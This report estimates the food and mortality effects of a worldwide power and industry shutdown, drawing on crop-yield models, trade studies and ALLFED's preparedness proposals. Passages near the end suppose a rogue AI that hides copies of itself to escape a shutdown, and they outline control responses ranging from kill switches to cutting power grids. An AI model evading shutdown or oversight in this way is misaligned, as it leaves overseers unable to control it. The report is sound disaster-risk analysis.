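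A partial worldwide shortage began in 2026, when war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About 34 per cent of internationally traded urea normally passes through it, according to Food Ingredients First's *Strait of Hormuz crisis exposes fertilizer supply risks and food security pressures*. Since the IEA says just under 30 per cent of urea is traded, the closure threatened about a tenth of world production. Svein Tore Holsether, head of the fertiliser company Yara, said the world could produce up to ten billion fewer meals a week. That would be about 6 per cent of the world's meals, if everyone ate three a day. Holsether has a commercial interest in stressing fertiliser's importance, but his figure is not absurd for a loss of that size.

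Qu Dongyu, the FAO's director-general, explained in MercoPress' *Strait of Hormuz closure, FAO warns of fertilizer scarcity* (2026) that crops need fertiliser at particular stages of growth, and that a delay of a few weeks can lead farmers to use less or none. A power cut at one of those stages could therefore reduce a harvest months after the electricity returned.

The world had absorbed the shock fairly well by autumn. Nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels in September, although phosphate and sulphur remained scarce, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping* (2026). EconoTimes' *Hormuz Fertilizer Disruptions Raise 2027 Food Supply Risks* (2026) reported that the FAO still expected the second-largest cereal harvest on record in 2026. But many farmers had bought their fertiliser before the war, so much of the damage may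 appear in 2027. On 14 October a UN official warned of a food crisis in parts of Asia and Africa unless the United States and Iran agreed within weeks to let fertiliser through, according to Wongcha-um and Ghoshal's *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis* (2026).

During the Hormuz closure, farmers and fertiliser factories in most countries still had fuel and electricity, although Cuba, under the American blockade, was short of both. A worldwide shutdown would stop most of those factories. Neither the closure nor the shortages in the three countries show what harvests would be like after that, so researchers have had to model them.

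## A model of world harvests without working industry

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much farmers could still grow if industry stopped working everywhere. They predicted that average yields of the main crops would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, and by 35 to 48 per cent once stocks of fuel and chemicals had run out.

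They were thinking of an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm, a worldwide cyberattack or a pandemic so deadly that people stopped going to work. Any of these might cause what they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a lasting worldwide failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it. They did not consider a deliberate shutdown. A shutdown lasting a week or a month would probably do far less harm to crops, unless it came at a bad time of year.

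### How the model works

The model covers wheat, maize, rice and soya beans, which provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat. Moersdorf and colleagues divided the world into cells about 9 kilometres across and collected data on the yield of each crop in each cell. They added data on how much nitrogen and pesticide farmers apply, what share of the land they irrigate, and whether they use machines. The researchers also included temperature, the length of the growing season and soil quality, so that they would not attribute differences caused by the climate to fertiliser.

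For each crop they then fitted a generalised linear model, which in this case is an equation of the form

ln(*Y*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*N* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*I* + *b*₄*M* + terms for climate and soil

Here *Y* is the expected yield, *N* is the nitrogen applied per hectare, *P* is the pesticide and *I* is the irrigated share of the land. *M* is 1 if farmers use machines and 0 if they don't. Fitting the model means finding the values of *b* that best match present yields. Actual yields scatter around the expected yield, and the researchers described this scatter with a gamma distribution, which suits quantities that are never negative and occasionally very high.

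Because the equation gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects of the inputs multiply. If losing machines cut a yield by 36 per cent and losing irrigation cut it by 20 per cent, a farm that lost both would keep 0.64 × 0.80, or about 51 per cent, of its harvest.

The most important input varies by crop. For maize it is irrigation, and going from the highest level to none lowers the yield by 40 per cent. For soya beans the largest effect comes from machinery, at 36 per cent. Wheat loses 45 per cent without nitrogen and 39 per cent without pesticides. The results for rice are less convincing. The paper gives nitrogen's effect on rice as 45 per cent in one sentence and 18 per cent in another, and the model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent if farmers stopped using pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues suspect that poorly matched data caused the pesticide result.

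### Living off stocks, then without them

To simulate the catastrophe, the researchers lowered the inputs in two phases and left the fitted equation, the climate and the soil unchanged.

| Input | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery | All of it, running on stored diesel | None |
| Synthetic nitrogen | About 12% of normal use | None |
| Pesticides | About 12% of normal use | None |
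| Manure | Only from working cattle | Only from working cattle |
| Irrigation | Only where it needs no electricity or fuel | Only where it needs no electricity or fuel |

The nitrogen figure comes from a projected world surplus of 14.5 million tonnes in 2020, against expected use of 118.8 million tonnes. Nobody had figures for pesticide stocks, so the researchers assumed they would cover the same share of normal use. They expected people to slaughter most livestock for food and keep one working animal for every five hectares. These animals would supply about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

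The assumption about diesel is optimistic. World diesel stocks are about 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so the stocks would cover a year's farm work if nobody else used them. But the world normally burns through them in about six weeks. Governments would have to reserve the diesel for farms almost at once, while hospitals, water companies and data centres were running generators on it.

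Wheat shows how the two phases work. A farmer who normally spreads 150 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen on each hectare would have 18 kilograms left in the first year, plus 8 from manure, and only the 8 from manure after that. The model predicts that the world's wheat harvest would fall to 63% of its current level in the first year and 52% in later years. Most of the loss comes early because wheat depends heavily on nitrogen and pesticides, which nearly run out straight away.

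The soya bean harvest falls differently, from 100 tonnes to 85 and then to 58. Soya beans take nitrogen from the air, so the large drop comes when the tractors stop. Multiplying the first-year harvest of 85 tonnes by 0.64, the effect of losing machinery, gives 54 tonnes, which is close to the model's 58. The difference is about what one would expect if some soya farms already worked without machines.

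| Crop | Loss in the first year | Loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soya beans | 15% | 42% |

North America and Oceania lose the most, about 30 per cent of their yields in the first year and 48 per cent later. Losses in Europe and South America rise from about 25 to 44 per cent. Asia loses about 32 per cent on average over the two phases. The worst local losses, up to 75 per cent, are in Central Europe and other places where farmers use a lot of fertiliser, pesticide and machinery.

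Africa loses the least, about 26 per cent on average, though the model shows little change across much of the continent. The averages are weighted by production, so the irrigated Nile region and South Africa, which both lose a lot of maize, count for more than large areas of low-yielding farmland.

A region that loses a small percentage of its harvest may still produce little food if its yields were already low. A German wheat field that lost half its yield might still produce more grain per hectare than an unfertilised African maize field that lost nothing.

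### How far to trust the predictions

Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the model to a random 80 per cent of the cells and tested it on the rest. They scored the fit with McFadden's ρ², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the same yield everywhere and rises as the predictions improve. Scores ranged from 0.32 for soya beans to 0.47 for maize. The researchers call this a good fit, based on a rule that scores between 0.2 and 0.4 are excellent. But that rule comes from models of how people choose between alternatives, so it is only a loose guide for crop yields.

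The test was also fairly easy, because neighbouring cells tend to have similar weather, soil and farming, and a random split leaves many test cells next to cells the model was trained on. In *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas*, Ahvo, Heino and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in a separate model by holding back whole blocks of 144 cells for testing.

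A more serious limitation is that the test measures only how well the model reproduces present yields, not how well it predicts what happens when farmers suddenly lose their inputs. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban is one of the few real events that can serve as a check. After the ban, the main rice harvest fell by 37 per cent, even though most farmers still had water and fuel. The model predicts a first-year loss of 32 per cent for rice worldwide, including the effect of losing pumped irrigation. One country cannot confirm a world average, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the rice estimate is too high.

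The method may still exaggerate losses in general. Moersdorf and colleagues compared the predicted yield after the catastrophe with today's actual yield, not with the model's prediction for today. They also counted any predicted gain as zero, reasoning that a catastrophe would not improve harvests. Suppose the model predicts that two equal fields each yield 5 tonnes today, but one actually yields 4 tonnes and the other 6. Even with no change in inputs, the first field would show no loss and the second a loss of 1 tonne, so the combined harvest would seem to fall by 10 per cent. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this inflates the study's results. It might partly explain why Africa shows a similar loss in both phases, although most of its farmers use few inputs.

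Moersdorf and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, mainly because they had to leave out several factors, the most important of which is seed. Many farmers in industrial countries buy new seed every year, and most maize grows from hybrids bred to do well for a single season. Seed saved from hybrids often performs badly, and there may not be enough seed of the older, hardier varieties to plant all the world's fields.

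The model may already include part of the harvest lost without good seed, though. Farms with good seed also tend to have tractors and fertiliser, so a model without data on seed will attribute some of the seed's benefit to the tractors and fertiliser. Simulating the loss of tractors and fertiliser then removes some of the seed's benefit too. The model would therefore overstate the loss if farmers lost their tractors but could still get good seed.

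The model's measure of machinery is also crude. The researchers had no detailed world map of farm machines, so they used a map of how farmers till the soil and assumed that those who plough by machine also sow and harvest by machine. They treated farms that do little ploughing as mechanised too, because most of them are in the Americas and Australia. Each map cell is classed as either mechanised or not, so the model cannot show what happens when farmers have half the diesel they need.

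The model's central weakness is that it compares different places, while a catastrophe would change one place suddenly. Farmers who have always worked without fertiliser have suitable seed, tools, animals and crop rotations. A farmer in Iowa who lost fertiliser and diesel overnight would have none of these, and might do much worse than the model predicts. But decades of fertiliser would have enriched the soil, and Ahvo and colleagues point out that the stored phosphorus could soften a brief shortage. The model might therefore underestimate the first harvest and overestimate the next few.

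The model also predicts yields per hectare on the assumption that farmers keep planting the same fields, which they may not manage to do. The four crops cover roughly 700 million hectares, so at one animal for every five hectares, farmers would need about 140 million working cattle. That is only a tenth of the world's herd, but very few cattle in Europe or North America have ever pulled a plough, and people would have to make the ploughs. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that people could make and distribute such tools, and say that losses would be larger otherwise.

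Planted area can shrink sharply, as it did in Venezuela. In April 2019, after a series of blackouts, Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) cited a Reuters report that farmers had sown only 17,500 hectares of rice, a third of the area planted a year earlier. The blackouts reduced the supply of pumped water, but they cannot explain the whole drop because Venezuelan agriculture had been in decline for years.

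The age of the data matters less. The yields date from about 2010 and the other data from about 2005 to 2015. Farming has changed since then, but broadly the same regions still depend on industry.

### Earlier and later estimates

The predicted losses have changed as researchers changed their methods. An earlier study assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, a fall of 60 per cent. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf 2021), the lead author's thesis, used an earlier version of the model and put the losses at 10 to 30 per cent in the first year and 34 to 43 per cent later. The difference between the thesis and the published paper suggests that a few percentage points mean little.

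Ahvo and colleagues provide the best independent comparison. They studied 12 crops using a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Their model compares each place with others in a similar climate that already use fewer inputs. When they halved fertiliser, pesticides and machinery in the model, world maize production fell by about 26 per cent and wheat by about 20 per cent. Cutting these inputs by three quarters lowered maize production by nearly 40 per cent. They left irrigation unchanged, so their estimated losses should be smaller than those in a world without electric pumps.

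Both studies found the largest losses in the high-yielding regions that export much of the world's grain, but they disagree about which inputs matter most. Ahvo and colleagues attribute most of the loss to fertiliser, while Moersdorf and colleagues found larger effects from irrigation and machinery for several crops. The results for Australia also differ. Moersdorf's model puts Oceania among the worst-affected regions even while tractors are still running, but in Ahvo's model a 50 per cent cut in inputs lowers Australian wheat production by only 1 per cent. Some of this gap arises because Moersdorf's model cuts fertiliser much more deeply in the first year. Both studies infer the effect of a sudden loss from differences between places, and this weakness remains even though they agree on the main pattern.

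Losses in the exporting regions would spread through trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) takes the yield losses from Moersdorf's second phase and reduces each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. Most countries lose between 25 and 50 per cent of their imports of the four crops, so a country whose own farms hardly suffered could still run short. The researchers regard these import losses as a minimum because they left out export bans and the loss of fuel for ships and lorries.

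In *No Place to Hide?* (August 2026), Jehn, Rössler and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on which parts of the world could best withstand a global catastrophe. They reproduced a version of Moersdorf's yield map but did not make a new estimate. They write that regions using little fertiliser and pesticide should keep producing as much food as they do now. The original study does not support so strong a claim, because its model is least accurate where yields are low and still gives Africa an average loss of about a quarter. Florian Ulrich Jehn also worked on the original study and led the trade study, so neither the trade study nor this review is an independent check.

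Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that more organic and small-scale farming would make the food system more resilient, though they acknowledge it may need more land or labour. Justus Wesseler, an agricultural economist at Wageningen University, disagreed and thought it more important to give farmers economic reasons to develop new solutions, according to Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* (2024). In the model, low-input farms also lose little partly because they produce little to begin with. A field that always yields 3 tonnes is no better in a crisis than one that drops from 6 tonnes to 3, and the second produces twice as much in normal years.

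### A week, a month or a planting season

Moersdorf and colleagues did not simulate outages that ended within the year. Their model uses yearly totals, so it cannot distinguish a week without irrigation in January from one in July. But their nitrogen figures give a rough idea of how long farmers could manage if fertiliser factories stopped.

The surplus of about 12 per cent equals about six weeks of use. If factories stop for a fraction *f* of the year, the shortage is about *f* − 0.12, or zero if the result is negative.

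| Length of worldwide outage | Share of the year's nitrogen not produced | Shortage after using the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2% | None |
| One month | 8% | None |
| Four months | 33% | 21% |
| One year | 100% | 88% |

This calculation is optimistic. The surplus is projected rather than measured, and much of it might not be where it is needed. Factories would also need time to restart. Still, the calculation suggests that a short outage would not cause a serious worldwide shortage of fertiliser.

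A week without power would do most of its damage by disrupting water supply and storage. Farmers with diesel in their own tanks could keep working, but electric pumps and grain dryers would stop at once. The loss might be severe for flowering rice or a damp maize harvest, and close to nothing for wheat dormant under snow. Livestock would be in more immediate danger, as chickens in a sealed, crowded shed can die within hours if the fans stop in hot weather. The model includes animals only as a source of manure and labour.

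After a month, fuel would matter more. Filling stations and fuel depots would need generators, and many farms would have emptied their tanks. If the outage covered the few weeks in which a region sows its main crop, some fields might go unplanted. One badly timed month could therefore reduce a region's harvest that year by more than the 48 per cent the model predicts for wheat after years without industry. But sowing depends more on diesel and seed than on the grid, so governments could prevent much of this loss by getting both to farms beforehand.

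A worldwide outage in any month would come at a bad time for some farmers. In April and May, Americans are sowing maize, Europeans are fertilising wheat, and Brazilians and Argentines are finishing the soya harvest. In October, Americans are harvesting maize and soya beans while Brazilians sow. January is quieter in most of the northern hemisphere, but Indian farmers are irrigating their wheat and South American crops are growing.

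If the power stayed off for a whole growing season, the outcome would begin to resemble the model's first year. Irrigated crops would suffer most because they would lose nearly all their pumped water. The table implies that about a fifth of the year's nitrogen would also be missing. Ahvo and colleagues found that cutting all the inputs in their study by a quarter lowered world wheat production by 15 per cent, but a fertiliser shortage alone might have a smaller effect. In most well-fertilised fields, the last few kilograms of nitrogen add the least to the harvest, so farmers could limit the damage by spreading a reduced supply thinly. Moersdorf's equation does not include this effect, because in it each extra kilogram raises the yield by the same percentage.

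Some of the harm would come a year later. Farmers who used up the surplus during the outage would start the next season without a reserve, and might still be waiting for factories to catch up.

People could go hungry well before a poor harvest, because stored food still has to reach them. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how the American food supply depends on electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checks the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the grid but power returned within weeks or months, people would eat much less, although there would probably be enough calories for everyone if the authorities shared them fairly. If recovery from an electromagnetic pulse took a year, famine could follow. These findings cover one rich country that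 grows a great deal of food, and one series of blackouts is a limited test, but like the stock figures, they indicate that the danger increases sharply between a few months and a year.

Jehn also considers the length of the outage decisive. He told Advanced Science News that many of the worst predictions would not come true if power returned within a few months, because factories could make fertiliser and fuel again.

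### If governments caused the outage

Unlike most of the disasters Moersdorf and colleagues had in mind, a planned shutdown would leave the grid, fertiliser factories and refineries largely undamaged. The model's second phase would therefore apply only if the authorities kept the power off for more than a year, or could not restart it.

An electromagnetic pulse attack would come closer to the model's assumptions. Large transformers are slow to replace, so if a worldwide attack destroyed many of them, some regions could miss two growing seasons.

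A shutdown limited to one region would be less harmful than the model suggests in one respect, because farmers could import fertiliser and fuel. But the regions of the United States, Europe and China with most of the world's data centres also include many of the farming areas that depend most on industry. Shutting down their grids could reduce food exports to countries that had kept their own power on.

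With warning, officials could also deliver diesel and fertiliser to farms before the shutdown, or leave power on for irrigation and fertiliser factories. But they could not count on being able to delay the shutdown until after the harvest.

Farmers would face a similar problem of timing, because officials could not say when the power would return while they were still searching for hidden copies of the AI. A farmer expecting a long outage would be wise to save seed, sow soya beans instead of maize, slaughter most of the livestock and train a few cattle to work. If the power came back three weeks later, the farmer would have needlessly given up a normal maize crop and most of the herd.

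## How many people could be fed

If industry stopped everywhere, the first year's harvests might provide almost enough food for everyone, provided people ate the grain that farmers now feed to animals. Later harvests would feed roughly three quarters of the world's population. Both estimates assume that food reaches the people who need it, but without power, deliveries would probably fail long before harvests did.

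### Turning lost harvests into people

The world's food supply reached 3,016 calories per person per day in 2023, passing 3,000 for the first time, according to FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*. This figure covers food that reaches shops and kitchens, including what people later throw away. It leaves out more than half of the grain, because people ate only 45 per cent of cereals directly. Animals ate 35 per cent, and the rest went to seed, losses, processing and non-food uses such as fuel.

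The share of grain that people eat depends on the crop. FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) forecast that the world would use 803 million tonnes of wheat in 2025/26, of which people would eat 547 million. It forecast that the world would use 1,574 million tonnes of maize, barley and other coarse grains, of which people would eat 234 million and animals 927 million.

Nobody seems to have published a figure for how many people the harvests in Moersdorf's model could feed. The estimate below is simple arithmetic, not a research finding, and it needs several rough assumptions:

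1. Cereals that people eat directly supply about 1,280 calories per person per day. Other plant foods supply about 1,200, and meat, milk, eggs and fish about 530.
2. If 45 per cent of cereals supply 1,280 calories, the 35 per cent that animals eat could supply about 1,000 more. People would then give up the 530 from animals and fish, so the total would rise to about 3,480.
3. Moersdorf and colleagues predicted separate losses for wheat, maize and rice. Weighted by the size of each harvest, with all coarse grains treated as maize, these come to about 32 per cent in the first year and 46 per cent later. Assume that all other foods fall by the same percentages.
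4. A person needs 2,100 calories a day, the ration that Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, used for the United States. Richards also assumed that Americans in an emergency would waste 13 per cent of their food. At that rate, the supply has to be 2,100 ÷ 0.87, or about 2,410 calories.

| Situation | Who eats the feed grain | Calories per person per day | Share of people with enough |
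|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Animals | 3,020 | 125% |
| Today | People | 3,480 | 144% |
| First year without industry | Animals | 2,050 | 85% |
| First year without industry | People | 2,360 | 98% |
| Later years | Animals | 1,630 | 67% |
| Later years | People | 1,880 | 78% |

In later years, there would be enough food for about 5.6 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people if animals were still fed their share, and for about 6.5 billion if people ate that share instead.

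The weakest assumption is about foods other than cereals, because Moersdorf's model covers only one of them, soya beans. Cassava and yams need little fertiliser, so their harvests might hardly fall, while sugar and palm oil need factories to process them. If output of the other plant foods stayed at its present level, the 78 per cent would rise to about 101 per cent. If their output fell by three quarters, the figure would drop to about 63 per cent. The calculation also assumes that farmers plant all their fields, but it leaves out grain now made into ethanol, cattle that live on grass, and any fish people could catch without diesel.

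If a food shortage of 22 per cent were shared equally, each person would eat about 1,630 calories a day, compared with 1,863 in the two Cuban cities surveyed in the 1990s. In an experiment at the University of Minnesota in 1944–45, 36 men lived on about 1,600 calories a day for six months. They lost roughly a quarter of their weight and became weak and apathetic, but none died, so a 22 per cent shortage would not necessarily kill 22 per cent of people. However, the men were young, healthy and under medical care, and they didn't have to plough a field by hand, which can take well over 3,000 calories a day.

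Equal sharing would also require moving enormous amounts of grain between continents, since most of the spare feed is in rich regions. Animals eat 55 per cent of the cereals in Europe but only 17 per cent in Africa, where people already eat most of the grain and get 188 calories a day from animal products. By the same arithmetic, using Moersdorf's regional losses, Europe could feed all its people in later years and have about 8 per cent left over. Africa could feed about 81 per cent of its people, even though its harvests would shrink much less.

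### Months of grain, days of groceries

If people used stored grain only to fill the gap left by poor harvests, it could last until some time in the third year. FAO's *Cereal Supply and Demand Brief* (2026), published on 6 November, forecast that stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season would equal 32.4 per cent of a year's use, including feed and fuel, or 3.9 months. If people ate nothing else, the stored grain would last about four and a half months.

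But much of the grain is stored away from where it would be needed. The main wheat exporters hold stocks equal to only about 20 per cent of what they use and export in a year, while world stocks equal 40 per cent of annual use. For coarse grains the figures are about 13 and 24 per cent. China holds a large share of the rest and would probably keep it. Wheat was also piling up in Russia and Ukraine in late 2026 because of export disruptions, even though most countries had working ports and electricity.

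The United States is unusually well supplied with food. Richards calculated that its stored crops could feed all Americans for 21 or 22 months from September, when stocks are lowest, and for almost 70 months from December. This would require rationing, less waste and no grain for animals or fuel. Richards was studying a disaster that destroys agriculture but leaves industry intact, so the estimate depends on working lorries, mills and refrigerators. Livestock would in principle add 165 days of food, but Richards expected Americans to preserve only about 30 per cent of the meat if they had to slaughter the animals quickly. Without refrigeration they would probably preserve less.

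Most of this food is in silos, while most people live in cities. There is no reliable worldwide figure for how long shops' stocks would last. Supermarkets in rich countries typically hold a few days' worth of fresh food and perhaps a week or two of rice, pasta and tins, and the warehouses that supply them hold a few weeks' stock at most. Panic buying could empty the shelves in a day. Customers without cash could not pay, and frozen food in the warehouses would spoil. In their 2026 review, Jehn and colleagues warn that cities could quickly become "death traps" because they depend on constant deliveries.

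Delivering enough grain to keep a city alive would take little fuel. Ten million people living on grain would need about 7,000 tonnes a day, or 280 lorry loads. If each lorry made a 600-kilometre round trip, they would burn about 60,000 litres of diesel a day, which two road tankers could carry. A government that had reserved the fuel and knew where the grain was could probably keep this up for months. It would have to start within a week or two, with few working telephones, and convince drivers that their own families would eat.

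People also have to be able to eat what arrives. Feed maize is hard and dry, so someone has to mill it or boil it for a long time. Soya beans are harmful unless cooked thoroughly. Cooking either one takes clean water and fuel, and many city households would have neither once the pumps stopped. A diet of little but maize causes pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that can kill, unless people first soak the grain in lime water or eat other foods as well.

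### Countries that depend on imports

About 20 per cent of the world's cereals are traded between countries. This trade normally protects countries from bad harvests because bad harvests rarely happen everywhere at once. In *The Largest Crop Production Shocks*, Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found that between 1961 and 2023, production in a typical country fell by about 30 per cent in its worst year, usually because of drought. Worldwide falls of more than 5 per cent were rare. The first-year loss in Moersdorf's model would be like nearly every country having its worst year at once.

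In Jehn and colleagues' 2025 trade model, most countries lose between 20 and 30 per cent of their wheat imports, although some in Africa and Europe lose 40 to 60 per cent. The largest losses by weight are in China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt. The model cannot simulate countries finding new suppliers. It also reduces exports only as much as yields, an assumption that favours importers. If a country that normally exports a quarter of its grain lost 30 per cent of its harvest, it would have less than it normally uses at home, and could export grain only if its own people or animals ate less.

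How exporters behaved would therefore matter more to importing countries than the size of the harvest. If a country grows half its grain and imports the rest, a 26 per cent fall in its own harvest and a 30 per cent fall in imports would reduce its supply by 28 per cent. If imports stopped completely, it would lose 63 per cent.

Exporters might be more willing to share food if they could slaughter their animals and free up the feed. Jehn and colleagues point out that inefficient livestock farming acts as a reserve, because people could eat the large quantities of grain it uses in an emergency. A world that had already stopped eating meat would have a smaller reserve, unless it stored the grain instead.

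### Proposals for living without industry

Most of the research on feeding people after such a collapse comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit co-founded by the engineer David Denkenberger. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes ALLFED's main proposals. It mentions a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI as one possible cause of the collapse, alongside solar storms, cyberattacks and nuclear pulses.

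Rationing is the most ordinary of the measures, and Cuba's experience suggests that it works if officials can still deliver the food. Denkenberger and his co-authors focused more on producing and moving food. They cite earlier work that found that farming at pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, could still feed everyone. On the world's 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, such yields would provide roughly 2,570 calories per person per day, slightly more than the 2,410 needed. But at such low yields farmers would have to keep about a tenth of the harvest as seed, which would use up the surplus, and every field that now grows cotton, coffee or tobacco would have to grow food.

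Farmers could also plant more land. Clearing forest with hand saws would take too long, so Denkenberger and colleagues suggest girdling the trees, which means cutting away a ring of bark so that they die, and burning them once they have dried out. The ash would fertilise the soil with potassium and phosphorus, but it would contain almost no nitrogen, which would be the main shortage. Farmers would have to get nitrogen from beans, lentils and groundnuts. Potatoes and yams would also help because they produce more calories per hectare than most grains.

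For transport, people could convert light cars into carts for horses or cattle and fit ships with sails. Some engines could run on wood gas, a mixture of carbon monoxide and hydrogen that forms when wood smoulders with too little air. Wood gas is the best tested of these ideas, since hundreds of thousands of vehicles used it in Europe during the Second World War. But at that time, workshops and factories could make the equipment.

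If food could not reach the cities, people might have to move to where the food is. Governments would need to work out in advance who would go where, and persuade the receiving areas to agree. Denkenberger and colleagues thought this planning might cost between $1 million and $30 million, about the same as planning for a disaster that blocks sunlight.

The plan would fail if nobody knew about it, so the researchers also proposed a backup radio network. Ten large shortwave stations that can transmit across an ocean would send instructions to 4,000 smaller receivers with their own power and printers. The equipment would stay unplugged until needed, to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse. According to an unpublished analysis, the network would cost about $5 million and put a receiver within a day's walk or ride of 80 per cent of the world's population. Each receiver would have to serve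 about 1.7 million people on average, so messengers and local officials would have to pass the instructions on to most people. The receivers could not reply at first, so the organisers would not know whether their instructions were helping.

The whole programme, including written instructions and trials, would cost about $30 million to $50 million. The same researchers estimate that protecting the world's grids from solar storms and nuclear pulses would cost around $100 billion. Preparation looks cheap by comparison, but it would produce mainly plans, manuals and radios, so the budget would cover instructions for a plough but not millions of ploughs.

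The researchers acknowledged that many of these measures were "theoretical only" and needed experiments. They did not know how quickly workshops could produce hand tools, how much food inexperienced people could grow by hand, or how well farmers could control pests without chemicals. By 2021, direct spending on this work was less than $100,000, mostly volunteers' time.

ALLFED researchers also worked on the yield model, the trade model and the 2026 review, so those studies are not independent evidence for the proposals. Historical cases are independent, but their results are mixed. Cuba replaced some tractors with oxen but kept importing food, and North Korea had a famine when most of its farm machinery stopped.

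### The comparison with AI safety

Denkenberger and his co-authors also asked whether preparing for a loss of industry would do more good per dollar than AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They measured the good as a percentage of humanity's long-term potential, the value of everything future generations might achieve. If civilisation collapsed and never recovered, most of that potential would be lost.

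They built two models with the same structure and different inputs. Most of the inputs to model 1 came from Denkenberger and a 2018 poll at a conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs to model 2. These are the average values for a worldwide loss of industry:

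| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | How many times more favourable model 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the disaster each year | 0.3% | 0.09% | 3.3 |
| Years for which preparations stay useful | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Share of long-term potential lost | 16% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 40% | 3% | 13 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million | 1.7 |

Multiplying the first four inputs and dividing by the cost gives a rough value per dollar. Model 1's result is about 210 times model 2's, and the largest single reason is that they use different estimates of how much preparation would help. Model 1's 40 per cent comes from the conference poll, while model 2's 3 per cent is Sandberg's own estimate. The people polled had just heard a presentation on the subject and had no experiments to go by, so their answer is little better than a guess.

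In both models, the next dollar spent on preparation nevertheless has at least a 99 per cent chance of doing more good than it would in AI safety, assuming that donors had already spent $3 billion on AI safety. For the last dollar of the programme, that chance is 88 per cent in model 1 and about 50 per cent in model 2.

The result for the next dollar depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Under this assumption, the 100,000th dollar is worth *k*/100,000, where *k* is a constant, and the average dollar between that one and the 30 millionth is worth about *k*/5,300,000. The next dollar is therefore worth about 50 times the average because so few people have worked on the problem. Any equally neglected project would get the same advantage, whether or not its first $100,000 bought anything useful.

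Denkenberger and colleagues call their conclusion robust because they had to make seven inputs in model 1, or four in model 2, pessimistic at once before AI safety ranked higher. But each pessimistic value was the bad end of a range that they or Sandberg had chosen, and those ranges could be too narrow. They also accept that errors in the models themselves would probably lower their confidence. The comparison dates from 2021, and both the danger from AI and the spending on it have changed since then.

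The models also treat AI and the loss of industry as separate risks. If governments might shut down the world's power to stop an AI, progress in AI could make a loss of industry more likely and preparing for it more valuable. A collapse would also delay advanced AI by many years, which some people would count as a benefit. The models include neither effect. They are reasonable grounds for spending a few hundred thousand dollars on trials of the cheapest ideas, but little help in deciding how to divide billions.

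### How many people might die

There is no sound estimate of how many people a worldwide shutdown would kill. Only rough comparisons are possible, and they depend most on how long the power stays off. The first three rows below apply death rates from real blackouts to the world's 8.3 billion people.

| Length of outage | Basis | Worldwide equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | Spain, 2025 | 5,000–55,000 deaths |
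| Up to four days | Texas, 2021, BuzzFeed News estimate | 120,000–280,000 deaths |
| Months, with outside help | Puerto Rico, George Washington University estimate | 7–8 million deaths |
| Years, with no industry | Harvest arithmetic above | 1.8–2.7 billion people without enough food |

The ranges reflect only the uncertainty in the original estimates, so they look more precise than they are. Deaths from cold inflate the Texas row, and deaths from the hurricane inflate the Puerto Rico row, but a worldwide outage would be deadlier because no outside help would come. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity and would lose less in an outage, though many of them rely on imported grain.

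The last row counts people without enough food, not deaths. Equal sharing, new farmland or smaller losses of other crops could keep many of them alive. But if lorries and ships stopped, billions of people could starve while grain sat in silos. For an outage of many months or years, the evidence cannot rule out either several million deaths or several billion. The claim that 90 per cent of people would die implies about 7.5 billion deaths. That is far more than the lost harvests could explain, so food distribution would have to collapse almost everywhere.

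## Deciding whether a shutdown would be worth its cost

Officials deciding whether to cut the power would have to compare the deaths a blackout might cause with those a rogue AI might cause, without knowing either number. In a framework for such decisions published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, argues that the harm an AI threatens should be at least roughly as large as the harm the response would do. This is a sensible minimum but too weak a test for a worldwide power cut, because the alarm might be false and the cut might not stop the AI.

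### Three classes of response

The framework groups responses by how much infrastructure they disrupt, and separates incidents in which an AI is working against people from those with no adversary.

| Class | Accidental incident | Adversarial incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: little disruption, up to one data centre | Automatic kill switches, human approval for important steps | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
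| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, dividing national networks | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, international action |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic harm |

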